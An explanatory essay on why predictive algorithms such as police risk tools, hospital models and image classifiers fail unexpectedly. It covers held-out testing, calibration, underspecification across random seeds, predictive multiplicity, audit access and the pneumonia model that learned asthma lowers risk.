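# Why predictive algorithms behave unexpectedly, and how to test them

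## How predictive algorithms work and how they are normally tested

A predictive algorithm is a procedure that turns data about a case into a score that estimates something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a released suspect will offend again. Most are now built with machine learning, in which a computer searches past records for patterns instead of following rules that a person wrote. Banks, hospitals, employers, welfare offices and the police use them. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) distinguishes place-based policing tools, which forecast where crime will happen, from person-based tools, which forecast who will commit crimes or be victims of them.

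Yeung and Harkens (2023) point out in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* that criminal justice officials have used statistics to rate people's riskiness since the late 1920s. Machine learning made these ratings more powerful and much harder to interpret. Builders usually test predictive tools before anyone relies on them, and the results often look good. Some of the tools later do things that their builders neither intended nor foresaw.

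### From records to a decision

A hypothetical county police force arrests and releases thousands of people a year, and its chief wants to know which of them will seriously hurt someone in the next twelve months. The force can't know that, but it has records of everyone it released over the past eight years, so its analysts start with those.

For each past release, the analysts list features, which are facts that the force knew on the day: the person's age, the number of earlier arrests, the years since the last one, the type of offence and the postcode. They then add a label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. Nobody records all violence, so the analysts use the closest measure in the database, which is whether police arrested the person again for a serious violent offence within the year. Re-arrest is therefore a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of another.

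The next step is training. In a simple model, each feature has a number called a weight. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The weights start out arbitrary. The training algorithm scores the past cases, compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. It repeats this until further adjustments no longer help. The formula with its final weights is the model.

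The force picks a threshold and flags everyone who scores above it. In this county, an officer then visits every flagged person at home. When the force sets the threshold, it is deciding which mistakes to accept, because a lower threshold means that it misses fewer violent people but makes more unnecessary visits.

One real tool of this kind is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, which Durham Constabulary in England built with Cambridge University to help officers with custody decisions. It went into use in May 2017, and *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) examines it in some detail. HART sorts arrested people by forecast into high risk (a serious offence within two years), moderate risk (a lesser offence) and low risk (no offence). It uses 34 features and learned from 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. Rather than weights,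 it uses 509 decision trees. Each tree follows a chain of if-then questions to a vote for one forecast, and the tool chooses the forecast with the most votes. Senior officers helped decide beforehand that missing a future serious offender should count as a worse error than wrongly flagging a harmless person. As a result, the tool makes roughly two over-cautious errors for every dangerous one.

### The held-out test

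Before using the model, the county's analysts run a held-out test to estimate how often it will be wrong. They set aside a fifth of the old records, train the model on the rest, and then use it to score the records they set aside. They know how those cases turned out, so they can count the errors. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the split between training and test data as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The split guards against overfitting, where a model fits coincidences in its training records and does badly on new ones.

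Scantamburlo and colleagues give three conditions under which a model's error rates in use will probably be close to its tested ones. The test set must be large enough, it must be kept out of training, and future cases must arise in the same way as the test cases did. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the police chief orders an arrest at every domestic call, or a new drug arrives in the county, the people the model scores next year will differ from those it learned from. Researchers call this distribution shift.

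HART shows how much this can matter even when the new records come from the same police force and computer system. A built-in check, which tested each tree on records left out of that tree's training, put the tool's overall accuracy at 68.5 percent. Accuracy fell to 62.8 percent in a second test, which used 14,882 custody events from 2013, the year after the training records ended. The high-risk forecasts worsened most. The share that were right fell from 48.5 to 33.8 percent, and the share of actual serious offenders that the tool identified fell from 72.6 to 52.8 percent. Scantamburlo and colleagues suspect that the mix of offenders had changed. They also note that random guessing in the right proportions would have scored 41 percent. That is a weak baseline, since calling everybody moderate risk would have been right 48 percent of the time.

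The held-out test also relies on the label meaning what its users think it means. The chief reads the score as the risk that a person will be violent, but the model predicts whether that person will be arrested for violence. A man who beats his partner is recorded as a "no" if the partner never calls the police, while another man who does the same on a heavily patrolled street is more likely to be recorded as a "yes". A model that predicted arrests perfectly would get a perfect mark and still mislead the chief. More testing of this kind can't expose the problem, because the held-out records use the same label as the training records.

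*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses another gap, the problem of selective labels. The county learns how people behave after release only if it releases them. People whom officers kept in custody had little chance to reoffend, so the test covers only those whom someone already thought safe enough to release. Lenders have the same problem, since they never see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) treats such gaps as questions of validity, the social scientists' term for whether a measurement captures what it should. Coston and Kawakami want agencies to raise these questions while deciding whether to build a tool.

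### A table of outcomes

Suppose the county scores 10,000 released people, and police will re-arrest 200 of them for serious violence within the year. The model flags 90 percent of those 200 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,800.

| | Re-arrested for serious violence | Not re-arrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

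The base rate is the share of all cases in which the predicted thing is true, here 2 percent (200 out of 10,000). The false positive rate is the share of people who were not re-arrested that the model flagged, here 5 percent (490 out of 9,800). Precision is the share of flags that were right, here about 27 percent (180 out of 670). So nearly three in four home visits go to somebody whom police would not have re-arrested for serious violence.

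Many people find this odd, since "catches 90 percent, wrongly flags 5 percent" sounds like a good model. The catch is that the 5 percent applies to a group 49 times as large as the group of true cases. Write b for the base rate, t for the share of true cases caught and f for the false positive rate, and

precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f).

If the base rate rises to 20 percent while t and f stay the same, precision rises to 82 percent. A vendor who quotes t and f from another city has therefore told the county very little about what share of its own flags will be right.

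Overall accuracy is even less useful here. The model classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 people correctly, or 94.9 percent, but a program that flagged nobody would be correct for 98 percent of them.

A model is calibrated if its risk scores match the actual rates, so that about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk turn out to be true cases. If the county's program printed "27 percent" beside each flagged name and "0.2 percent" beside everyone else, it would be well calibrated, because those are the rates of true cases in the table (20 out of 9,330 is 0.2 percent). If it printed "90 percent" beside the flagged names, it would be badly calibrated, even though every number in the table stayed the same. A program that gave all 10,000 people a risk of 2 percent would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't show who was at higher risk. When two groups have different base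 rates, a model generally can't have both equal calibration and equal error rates across them. This conflict underlies the dispute over COMPAS, a reoffending score that American courts use.

### What "unexpected" can mean

When people complain that an algorithm behaved unexpectedly, they may be talking about quite different things.

Sometimes unexpected behavior means wrong answers from a model that had tested well. American hospitals widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Liu and colleagues report that when outside researchers checked the model, it missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. Testing a model on cases from the place where it will be used would catch this sort of failure.

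They may instead mean a pattern of errors that nobody chose. The table above has 490 wrong flags in one cell, and it would look the same if all 490 people lived in two postcodes. A health programme in the United States used an algorithm that predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Its builders checked for racial disparities by comparing the predictions with actual costs, and the algorithm looked well calibrated for Black and white patients alike. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, because they faced more barriers to getting care. When researchers measured need more directly, they found large racial disparities in the predictions.

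People may also mean that an algorithm has an effect on the world that its design left out, which can happen even when its predictions are as accurate as promised. A 2011 Kentucky law told judges to consider a risk score and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. Such releases increased, but a 2019 study by Albright, described by Liu and colleagues, found that among moderate-risk defendants the short-term increase was 62 percent larger for white defendants than for Black defendants. Before the law, the racial difference in these releases had been negligible. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reports that around 2017 one of Facebook's ranking formulas gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which spread emotional and often low-quality posts. The company detected the problem only in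 2019.

Yeung and Harkens think that ordinary software development habits encourage this. A developer defines the inputs and outputs and sets aside everything else as "noise", including how officers collected the data and what they will do with the output. In the invented county, the home visits are noise in this sense. A flagged man may lose his job because of them. The visits may also lead to more arrests of flagged people, which then enter the next round of training data. This would create a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes the data later used to train or judge it.

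### How a deterministic program can surprise its authors

The county's program involves no randomness, so it always returns the same score for the same record. It can still surprise the people who made it, because none of them wrote the rule it follows. According to Scantamburlo and colleagues, designers choose the features, the possible answers and the family of formulas, and the learning algorithm picks the actual rule.

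Developers could print out every weight in a program and use them to calculate the score for any one record, but that wouldn't tell them how the program behaves over all the records it might be given. HART learned from 104,000 custody events. Even if each of its 34 features could take only two values, there would be about 17 billion possible profiles, and nobody has looked at what the tool does with most of them.

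Learned rules also rely on whatever correlated with the label in the old records, whether or not it had anything to do with the cause. Scantamburlo and colleagues imagine a pregnancy test that reads people's email. A program that looks for phrases such as "morning sickness" might work well enough across the general population, and the same program might fail completely on the inboxes of medical students.

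### Kinds of check, and what an auditor gets to see

The held-out test counts errors on records kept back from training. A stress test feeds the model cases chosen or altered to probe one weakness, such as the same arrest history with two postcodes. A simulation runs the model in an artificial county, so analysts can see how ten years of flags and visits might change the data. A trial in live use compares people or places that get the tool with others that don't, ideally assigned at random. In an outside audit, people other than the builders examine the system. An explanation method estimates which features pushed a score up or down.

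Most tests of predictive algorithms use old data. At the National Academies workshop, Youngsub Lee of University College London described a review of 161 studies of place-based predictive policing. Of these, 155 used old data and mainly measured accuracy, which doesn't show how police responses to the forecasts affect crime. Only six tested predictive policing in the field, and they found effects ranging from none to moderate. One of the six, in Philadelphia, compared different police responses to the forecasts. Marked patrol cars in the forecast areas were associated with 31 percent less property crime, while unmarked cars, or telling officers about the forecast, made no clear difference. None of these responses changed violent crime.

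How much an auditor can test depends on their access to the system. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only records of the system's past outputs. The yearly bias audits required by New York City's law on automated hiring tools use historical data, and auditors may use test data only where the historical data is insufficient. With such records, an auditor can fill in a table like the one above if the outcomes are included, but can't tell what score a person would have received with a different postcode.

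An auditor with query access chooses a model's inputs and sees its outputs. Computer scientists call this black-box access, and Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car. They argue that auditors should always have at least this much access, because queries give evidence about the model in use, whereas the same training data or code could have produced many different models.

Auditors can also be given access to the model and its data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides this into white-box access, to the weights and inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access, to materials such as training data and documentation. It argues that serious audits need both, because there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand a system by querying it, and a developer who knows the test questions can patch the answers.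 Cen and Alur's position is closer to this than it sounds, since they accept that queries reveal nothing about what the developers intended.

Recent experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained thousands of small models and audited them with varying resources. When the auditor estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own analysis model was big enough. Looking inside the audited model typically cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. But when the developer cheated by returning the model's answer to some other input, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions spotted the faked answers no better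 than chance, however many queries it made. These models had only five inputs each, so the exact figures won't carry over to a police database, but the contrast probably does. Partial access can also help. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) found that seeing scores instead of bare decisions can sharply reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, though it helps little when a model is close to the permitted limit.

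In practice, a tester's access to a system depends on who employs them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that internal teams may see everything, while outside researchers can often only query the system. Outsiders frequently can't even query police systems, and *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, by Purves, Davis and Gilbert, gives this as one reason there is so little evidence of bias in these systems or of their success in preventing crime.

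## Models that pass the same test and then behave differently: the 2020 underspecification experiments

The county's analysts could train their model twice on the same records, get the same held-out score both times, and still have two models that treat some people differently. Many of the arbitrary choices in training depend on the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order in which the program reads the records. Training a simple weighted sum usually produces about the same final weights whatever the starting weights were. A neural network, which passes data through many layers of weighted sums and may have millions of weights, can end up with many different sets of final weights.

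D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, most of them at Google, retrained image, text and medical models many times while changing almost nothing between runs (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The models scored about the same on the held-out test, but some did much better than others on stress tests.

### What underspecification means

A pipeline is the whole procedure that turns records into a tested model. It is underspecified if it could return many different models whose average error is close to the lowest achievable on new cases from the same distribution as the training records. This causes trouble when those models behave differently on cases from a different distribution. The held-out test can't tell these models apart because its cases come from the training distribution.

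Two versions of an epidemic model can fit early case counts equally well and still forecast very different peaks. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. We can estimate that difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. In the standard model, though, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and under 5 percent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues simulated this, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the program happened to start its search.

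### How the experiments worked

The researchers ran a working pipeline repeatedly, changing only something that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed. They checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave them all the same stress tests. Some tests compared accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others used data that differed from the training data in a known way, or altered a single case to see whether the output changed.

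A wide spread in stress-test results could have causes other than underspecification, so the researchers checked whether the spread was large compared with the spread on the held-out test, whether held-out scores predicted stress-test scores, and whether the differences were too systematic to be sampling noise. The method probably understates the problem because it varies only the random seed, which is one of many arbitrary choices in a pipeline.

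### Image recognition

ResNet-50 is a widely used neural network for identifying the object in a photograph. The researchers trained it 50 times, with a different seed each time, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, by varying the seed and starting weights in its last stage of training. The stress tests used damaged copies of the ImageNet test photographs and ObjectNet, a separate set showing familiar objects in varied settings.

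The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. About two thirds of runs usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
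| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 runs was more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on the held-out test. BiT was far more accurate on damaged photographs on average, but its spread on photographs with altered contrast was also about 20 times its held-out spread. The effect was much smaller for brightness and ObjectNet, so how much the seed matters depends on the weakness being tested.

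### Medical images and hospital records

The next models screened photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. The researchers made ten versions that differed only in their starting weights for the last stage of training, and tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The models' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Smaller samples produce more variation, and the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test. But a statistical check found that sample size alone would produce such a difference less than 1 time in 100. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

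The evidence from a skin-condition model was weaker. Across ten versions of the model, accuracy varied more for some skin types than it did overall, but the variation was distinguishable from sampling noise for only one of the four skin types examined.

The health-records experiment used a model that estimates, every six hours, whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury within two days. It was trained on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood, which staff usually measure routinely in the morning. A measurement at another hour often means that staff already suspect a problem. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, but when staff took a creatinine sample, it was present in 5 to 6 percent of cases before noon and about 9 percent after. A model can therefore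 use the time of a test as a sign that staff suspect a problem, and this may stop working in a hospital with a different routine.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs. As a stress test, they shifted the recorded times and then also removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant. They scored each version on roughly its average precision over all possible thresholds, on a scale up to 100. The gap between the best and worst versions grew modestly, from about 1.2 points on the ordinary data to 1.5 after the time shift and 1.7 after both changes. Much of the gap comes from the network designs rather than the seeds.

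The individual alarms changed much more. The researchers compared two versions that differed only in their seed. When they moved records from the early morning to the afternoon and removed the extra blood tests, one version raised 394 new alarms and the other raised 764. Only 103 of the new alarms were common to both versions.

### Why this differs from ordinary distribution shift

Most of these stress tests involve a distribution shift, but if the usual explanation of such failures applied, every version would fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark lesions they found suspicious. Because the ink helped predict the diagnosis, any model with the best possible held-out score had to use it, and retraining with a new seed would produce the same flaw.

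With underspecification, the same training data can produce models with the flaw and models without it. The researchers also proved that this can happen with a simple type of network. They could construct a small shift in the data that tripled one model's error but barely affected another model with the same held-out error. An agency that has tested only one trained model can't tell which kind of failure it has found. HART's loss of accuracy on the 2013 records could have been of either kind.

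The difference matters when someone tries to fix the model. Removing the ink would lower held-out accuracy, whereas an underspecified pipeline may be able to produce a better model with the same held-out accuracy. When the researchers retrained the kidney model without the time of day, it did as well as before on the held-out test. But it could still predict the time of day from the other data with 85 percent accuracy, so deleting a column doesn't necessarily remove its information.

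### Why a better held-out score doesn't cure it

An experiment in genetics suggests that training 50 models and keeping the one with the best held-out score wouldn't help much. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 simple linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants occur together, so the usual method sorts them into clusters and uses one variant from each as a proxy for the rest. Each model used a different selection from the same 129 clusters. The researchers trained all the models on British participants. The models performed similarly on other British people, but their results varied far more on people of other ancestry. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The model that used a standard genetics program's selection did slightly better than the rest on British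 people but no better on the others.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, explain why we should expect models that pass the same test to behave differently elsewhere. If all the birds in a photo collection appear in nature and all the cars in cities, a model can label the photos by looking at the object or at the background. Both approaches get the same score, and adding more photos of the same kind won't change that. Someone has to specify that the label refers to the object. Teney and colleagues conclude that one can't tell from held-out scores which model will work elsewhere without further assumptions.

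A held-out score is a poor guide to choosing between two runs of the same design, but a better score can still be a good reason to prefer one design over another. BiT, for example, beat ResNet-50 on the held-out test and on every stress test in the table.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Equally accurate models can disagree about particular people even without distribution shift. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of it. Both compare a baseline model with all competing models whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competitor replaced the baseline.

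Their smallest example has 100 people, 25 for each combination of two yes-or-no facts. The label is "yes" when exactly one of the facts is true. No model based on a weighted sum of the facts can classify all four groups correctly, but four such models each get a different group wrong and the other three right, so each is 75 percent accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50 percent. For every person, one model disagrees with the other three, so ambiguity is 100 percent.

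Accuracy limits how far this can go. When two yes-or-no models disagree about someone, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of people they disagree about therefore can't exceed their two error rates added together, which gives

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (baseline error rate) + ε.

Reoffending is hard to predict, so models with similar accuracy can disagree about many people. Marx and colleagues used eight American datasets on reoffending and court appearances, two of them drawn from the COMPAS records. On one of these, the best linear model was wrong about a third of the time. Switching to a single model at most one percentage point worse could change the predictions for 17 percent of people (discrepancy), and 44 percent would get a different prediction from at least one such model (ambiguity). Across all eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent. On the COMPAS data for violent offences,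 ambiguity was 72.9 percent for Black defendants and 37.2 percent for white defendants.

Ambiguity is a worst-case measure, since one unusual competitor is enough to count a person as contested. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure what typically happens instead. They draw many random resamples of the training records, train a model on each, and ask how often two of the models would agree about a given person. If B models vote on someone, with B₁ saying "will reoffend" and B₀ saying "won't", then

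self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

A unanimous vote gives 1. With 100 models, an 80–20 vote gives about 0.68 and an even split gives about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

When Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, the same type of model as HART, on COMPAS data, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5, which means their prediction depended almost entirely on which records happened to be in the training sample. Unlike in the violent-offence result above, the problem affected racial groups about equally, but the two studies used different kinds of model and different measures. Individual models also had very different error rates for the same group, so an auditor who tests a single model may find a racial gap that another training run wouldn't have produced.

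Singh and Castillo (2026) report less alarming results in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a study of RisCanvi, the tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They assembled records of more than 17,500 releases and searched for models that were similarly accurate and had similar gaps in error rates between groups. These models disagreed with one another much less than they would in the mathematical worst case. The amount of arbitrariness seems to depend heavily on the data and the type of model, so an agency has to measure it for its own tool.

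### Remedies and their costs

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the job the model will do. The county might, for example, test its model on records from a neighbouring force. It would be wise to set the tests and pass marks in advance, because analysts who try enough seeds will find one that passes by luck. The tests need to be designed by people who know the work well. The county would also need many tests, since models that did well on one stress test often did no better than other models on another. A pass applies only to the model tested, so the county would have to repeat the tests after every retraining.

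Retraining many times shows how much the models disagree, but it takes more computing and can easily miss disagreement. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models with ordinary software instead of searching through all the competitors, they found an ambiguity of 10 percent rather than 44, and a discrepancy of 7 percent rather than 17. Repeated training can therefore reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

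Averaging the models' predictions usually improves accuracy on the held-out test, because errors that differ between models partly cancel out. On stress tests, however, the average can include models that perform badly. D'Amour and colleagues found that the average of all 50 ResNet-50 models was less accurate on pixelated photographs than the best single model. An average is also harder to explain to the person being scored than one model's prediction, which Singh and Castillo consider a serious drawback in a prison.

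A system can also decline to predict when its models disagree. Cooper and colleagues tried this with a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, which requires a vote of roughly 85 to 15 among the models. On a census dataset, the error rate was about 8 percent for the people the system still scored and would have been close to 40 percent for those it declined to score, compared with 17 percent for a typical single model. But on the COMPAS data, the same rule would decline almost half of all cases, and somebody would still have to decide those. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends the measures of ambiguity and discrepancy to risk scores, points out that if a system declines every contested case, its refusal rate equals the ambiguity.

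Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the competing models assigns. This settles disagreements in the prisoner's favour and leaves no case undecided. But it can only lower scores, so it will probably miss more people who go on to reoffend. An outside audit had already found that RisCanvi misses many of them.

### Is the disagreement harmful?

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) discusses Creel and Hellman's argument that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't inherently a moral problem unless some other right requires the decision to be non-arbitrary. Disagreement between models can even help people. If every lender used the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejected would be rejected everywhere, whereas with different models the applicant might get a loan from another lender.

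Lockfisch and colleagues reply that such rights exist in medicine, where patients are entitled to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based treatment. Their reply seems at least as strong for prisons and police, because a prisoner can't apply to a second prison system with a different model the way a rejected borrower can try another bank. The claim that disagreement between models is harmless is stronger where people have many places to apply and little is at stake in each decision.

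### Repeating the tests on newer models

Lockfisch and colleagues repeated the seed experiment on a larger scale with 1,500 models for medical images. For each combination of dataset and network, they trained 50 models that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Nearly all the models in each group had statistically indistinguishable accuracy. Yet models in the same group disagreed on anywhere from 1.2 percent of images, for one network classifying blood cells, to 50 percent, for another classifying breast ultrasound scans after training on only 546 images.

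Larger networks reduced disagreement when they were also more accurate. On one set of retinal scans, a larger network raised accuracy from 86.7 to 91.1 percent and made more of the predictions stable. On chest X-rays, it didn't improve accuracy and barely changed stability. The models also sometimes agreed on a wrong answer for the X-rays, and declining to predict when models disagree can't catch those errors.

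In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They trained a model called BERT from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 versions were between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accurate, but they differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. Accuracy barely predicted which versions relied on them most.

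Later work suggests that the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, gives fairly consistent results. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty such training runs and found performance largely stable across random seeds. Results can still vary when developers later adapt a model to a particular task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that adapted models can have the same accuracy and still differ on individual cases. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed during adaptation moved scores by roughly twice the error margin that researchers usually report. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points to similar variation in medical imaging and argues that researchers need stronger evidence before saying one model beats another.

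*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) also found a wider spread under distribution shift. It tested small predictors that use a language model's internal states to estimate how far to trust its answers. Across five seeds, the standard deviation of their scores was 0.03 on familiar data, 0.07 on a dataset left out of training and 0.10 on a different kind of task. The spread shrank considerably when the researchers averaged over several datasets.

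Unlike the county's program, language models often choose their words partly at random, so their answers can vary from run to run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine trained models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the random seed used to generate the answers. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points and varied most on tests of only 30 or 40 questions. Unless an agency turned the randomness off, it could ask such a model to rate the same person twice and get two different ratings, even without retraining the model.

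## A hospital model that rated asthma patients as low risk, and what explanation methods can show

Stress tests work best when someone already suspects a weakness. In the 1990s, American researchers comparing models found a dangerous pattern that nobody had thought to test for. They found it because one of the models was simple enough to read.

The researchers, mostly at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. Each record had 46 facts from the start of the patient's stay, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient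 had asthma. The label was whether the patient died in hospital, and about 11 percent did.

The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They most wanted to avoid predicting survival for a patient who then died. Among the 30 percent of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5 percent died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of one another whether they picked out the safest 10 percent of patients or the safest 60 percent.

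### The asthma rule

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that rates patients as low risk if they are under 23 and have enough oxygen in their blood. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the rule-learning program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Neither of the 1990s papers mentions this rule, but Rich Caruana worked on the original project, and the 2015 team found the same pattern when they trained a new model on the 14,199 records.

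The rule matched the records, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that made these patients low risk.

Suppose 20 percent of asthma patients would die with ordinary care, and intensive care cuts this to 6 percent. Only the 6 percent death rate appears in the records. A model that predicts a 6 percent risk for these patients is perfectly calibrated, and it will also do well on the held-out test, because the asthma patients in the test set went to intensive care too. But the hospital wants to know how many would die without intensive care, and the labels only record what happened to patients who received it.

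The researchers knew about this danger in general terms. Ambrosino and colleagues point out that a model trained only on hospital patients has learned the risk of dying in hospital. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues say they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption does not hold for the asthma patients. Sending patients home at random would have tested it, but the team considered this unethical because some of them would be severely ill. They suggested a trial that would give the tool to some doctors but not others and compare how their patients did.

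With selective labels, the outcome is missing for some people. Here every outcome is recorded, but the outcomes reflect the care patients received, and the hospital needs to know their risk without that care. The county police force could have the same problem. If officers closely supervised the men they thought most dangerous, and the supervision worked, those men would have few re-arrests and the model might rate similar men as safe. Police attention can also increase recorded arrests, as on the heavily patrolled street.

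### Why the team gave up its neural networks

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a weighted sum of the features, scored 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the neural networks led by only about 0.02.

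The team judged the neural networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The team could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

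The worry seems reasonable, because the 2015 model also assigned lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. Nobody on the original project had noticed these patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care, but they hadn't yet confirmed it.

### Models that people can read

The 2015 model is a generalised additive model, a type that the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, its formula is

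log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The x's are the patient's features and β₀ sets the average risk. Each f is a curve that turns one feature into points, and the model adds up the points. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues also added terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and a reader can view each of these terms as a heat map. They used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

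Their model was at least as accurate as the harder-to-read models they tried on the same patients:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The model's age curve is flat at −0.27 points from age 18 to 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.35 at 86. The average risk of about 10 percent corresponds to −2.2 points. If the points for a patient's other features add up to zero, the model gives a risk of about 8 percent at age 40 and 14 percent at age 86. The curve also has a small jump at 67. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether it comes from changes in activity or health insurance at retirement, but they can't rule out a quirk of the data.

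Other curves reflected odd features of the records. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because the records had no values between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated heart rates in that range as normal, and the database stored them as zero. Patients with no recorded result for one kidney test had a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

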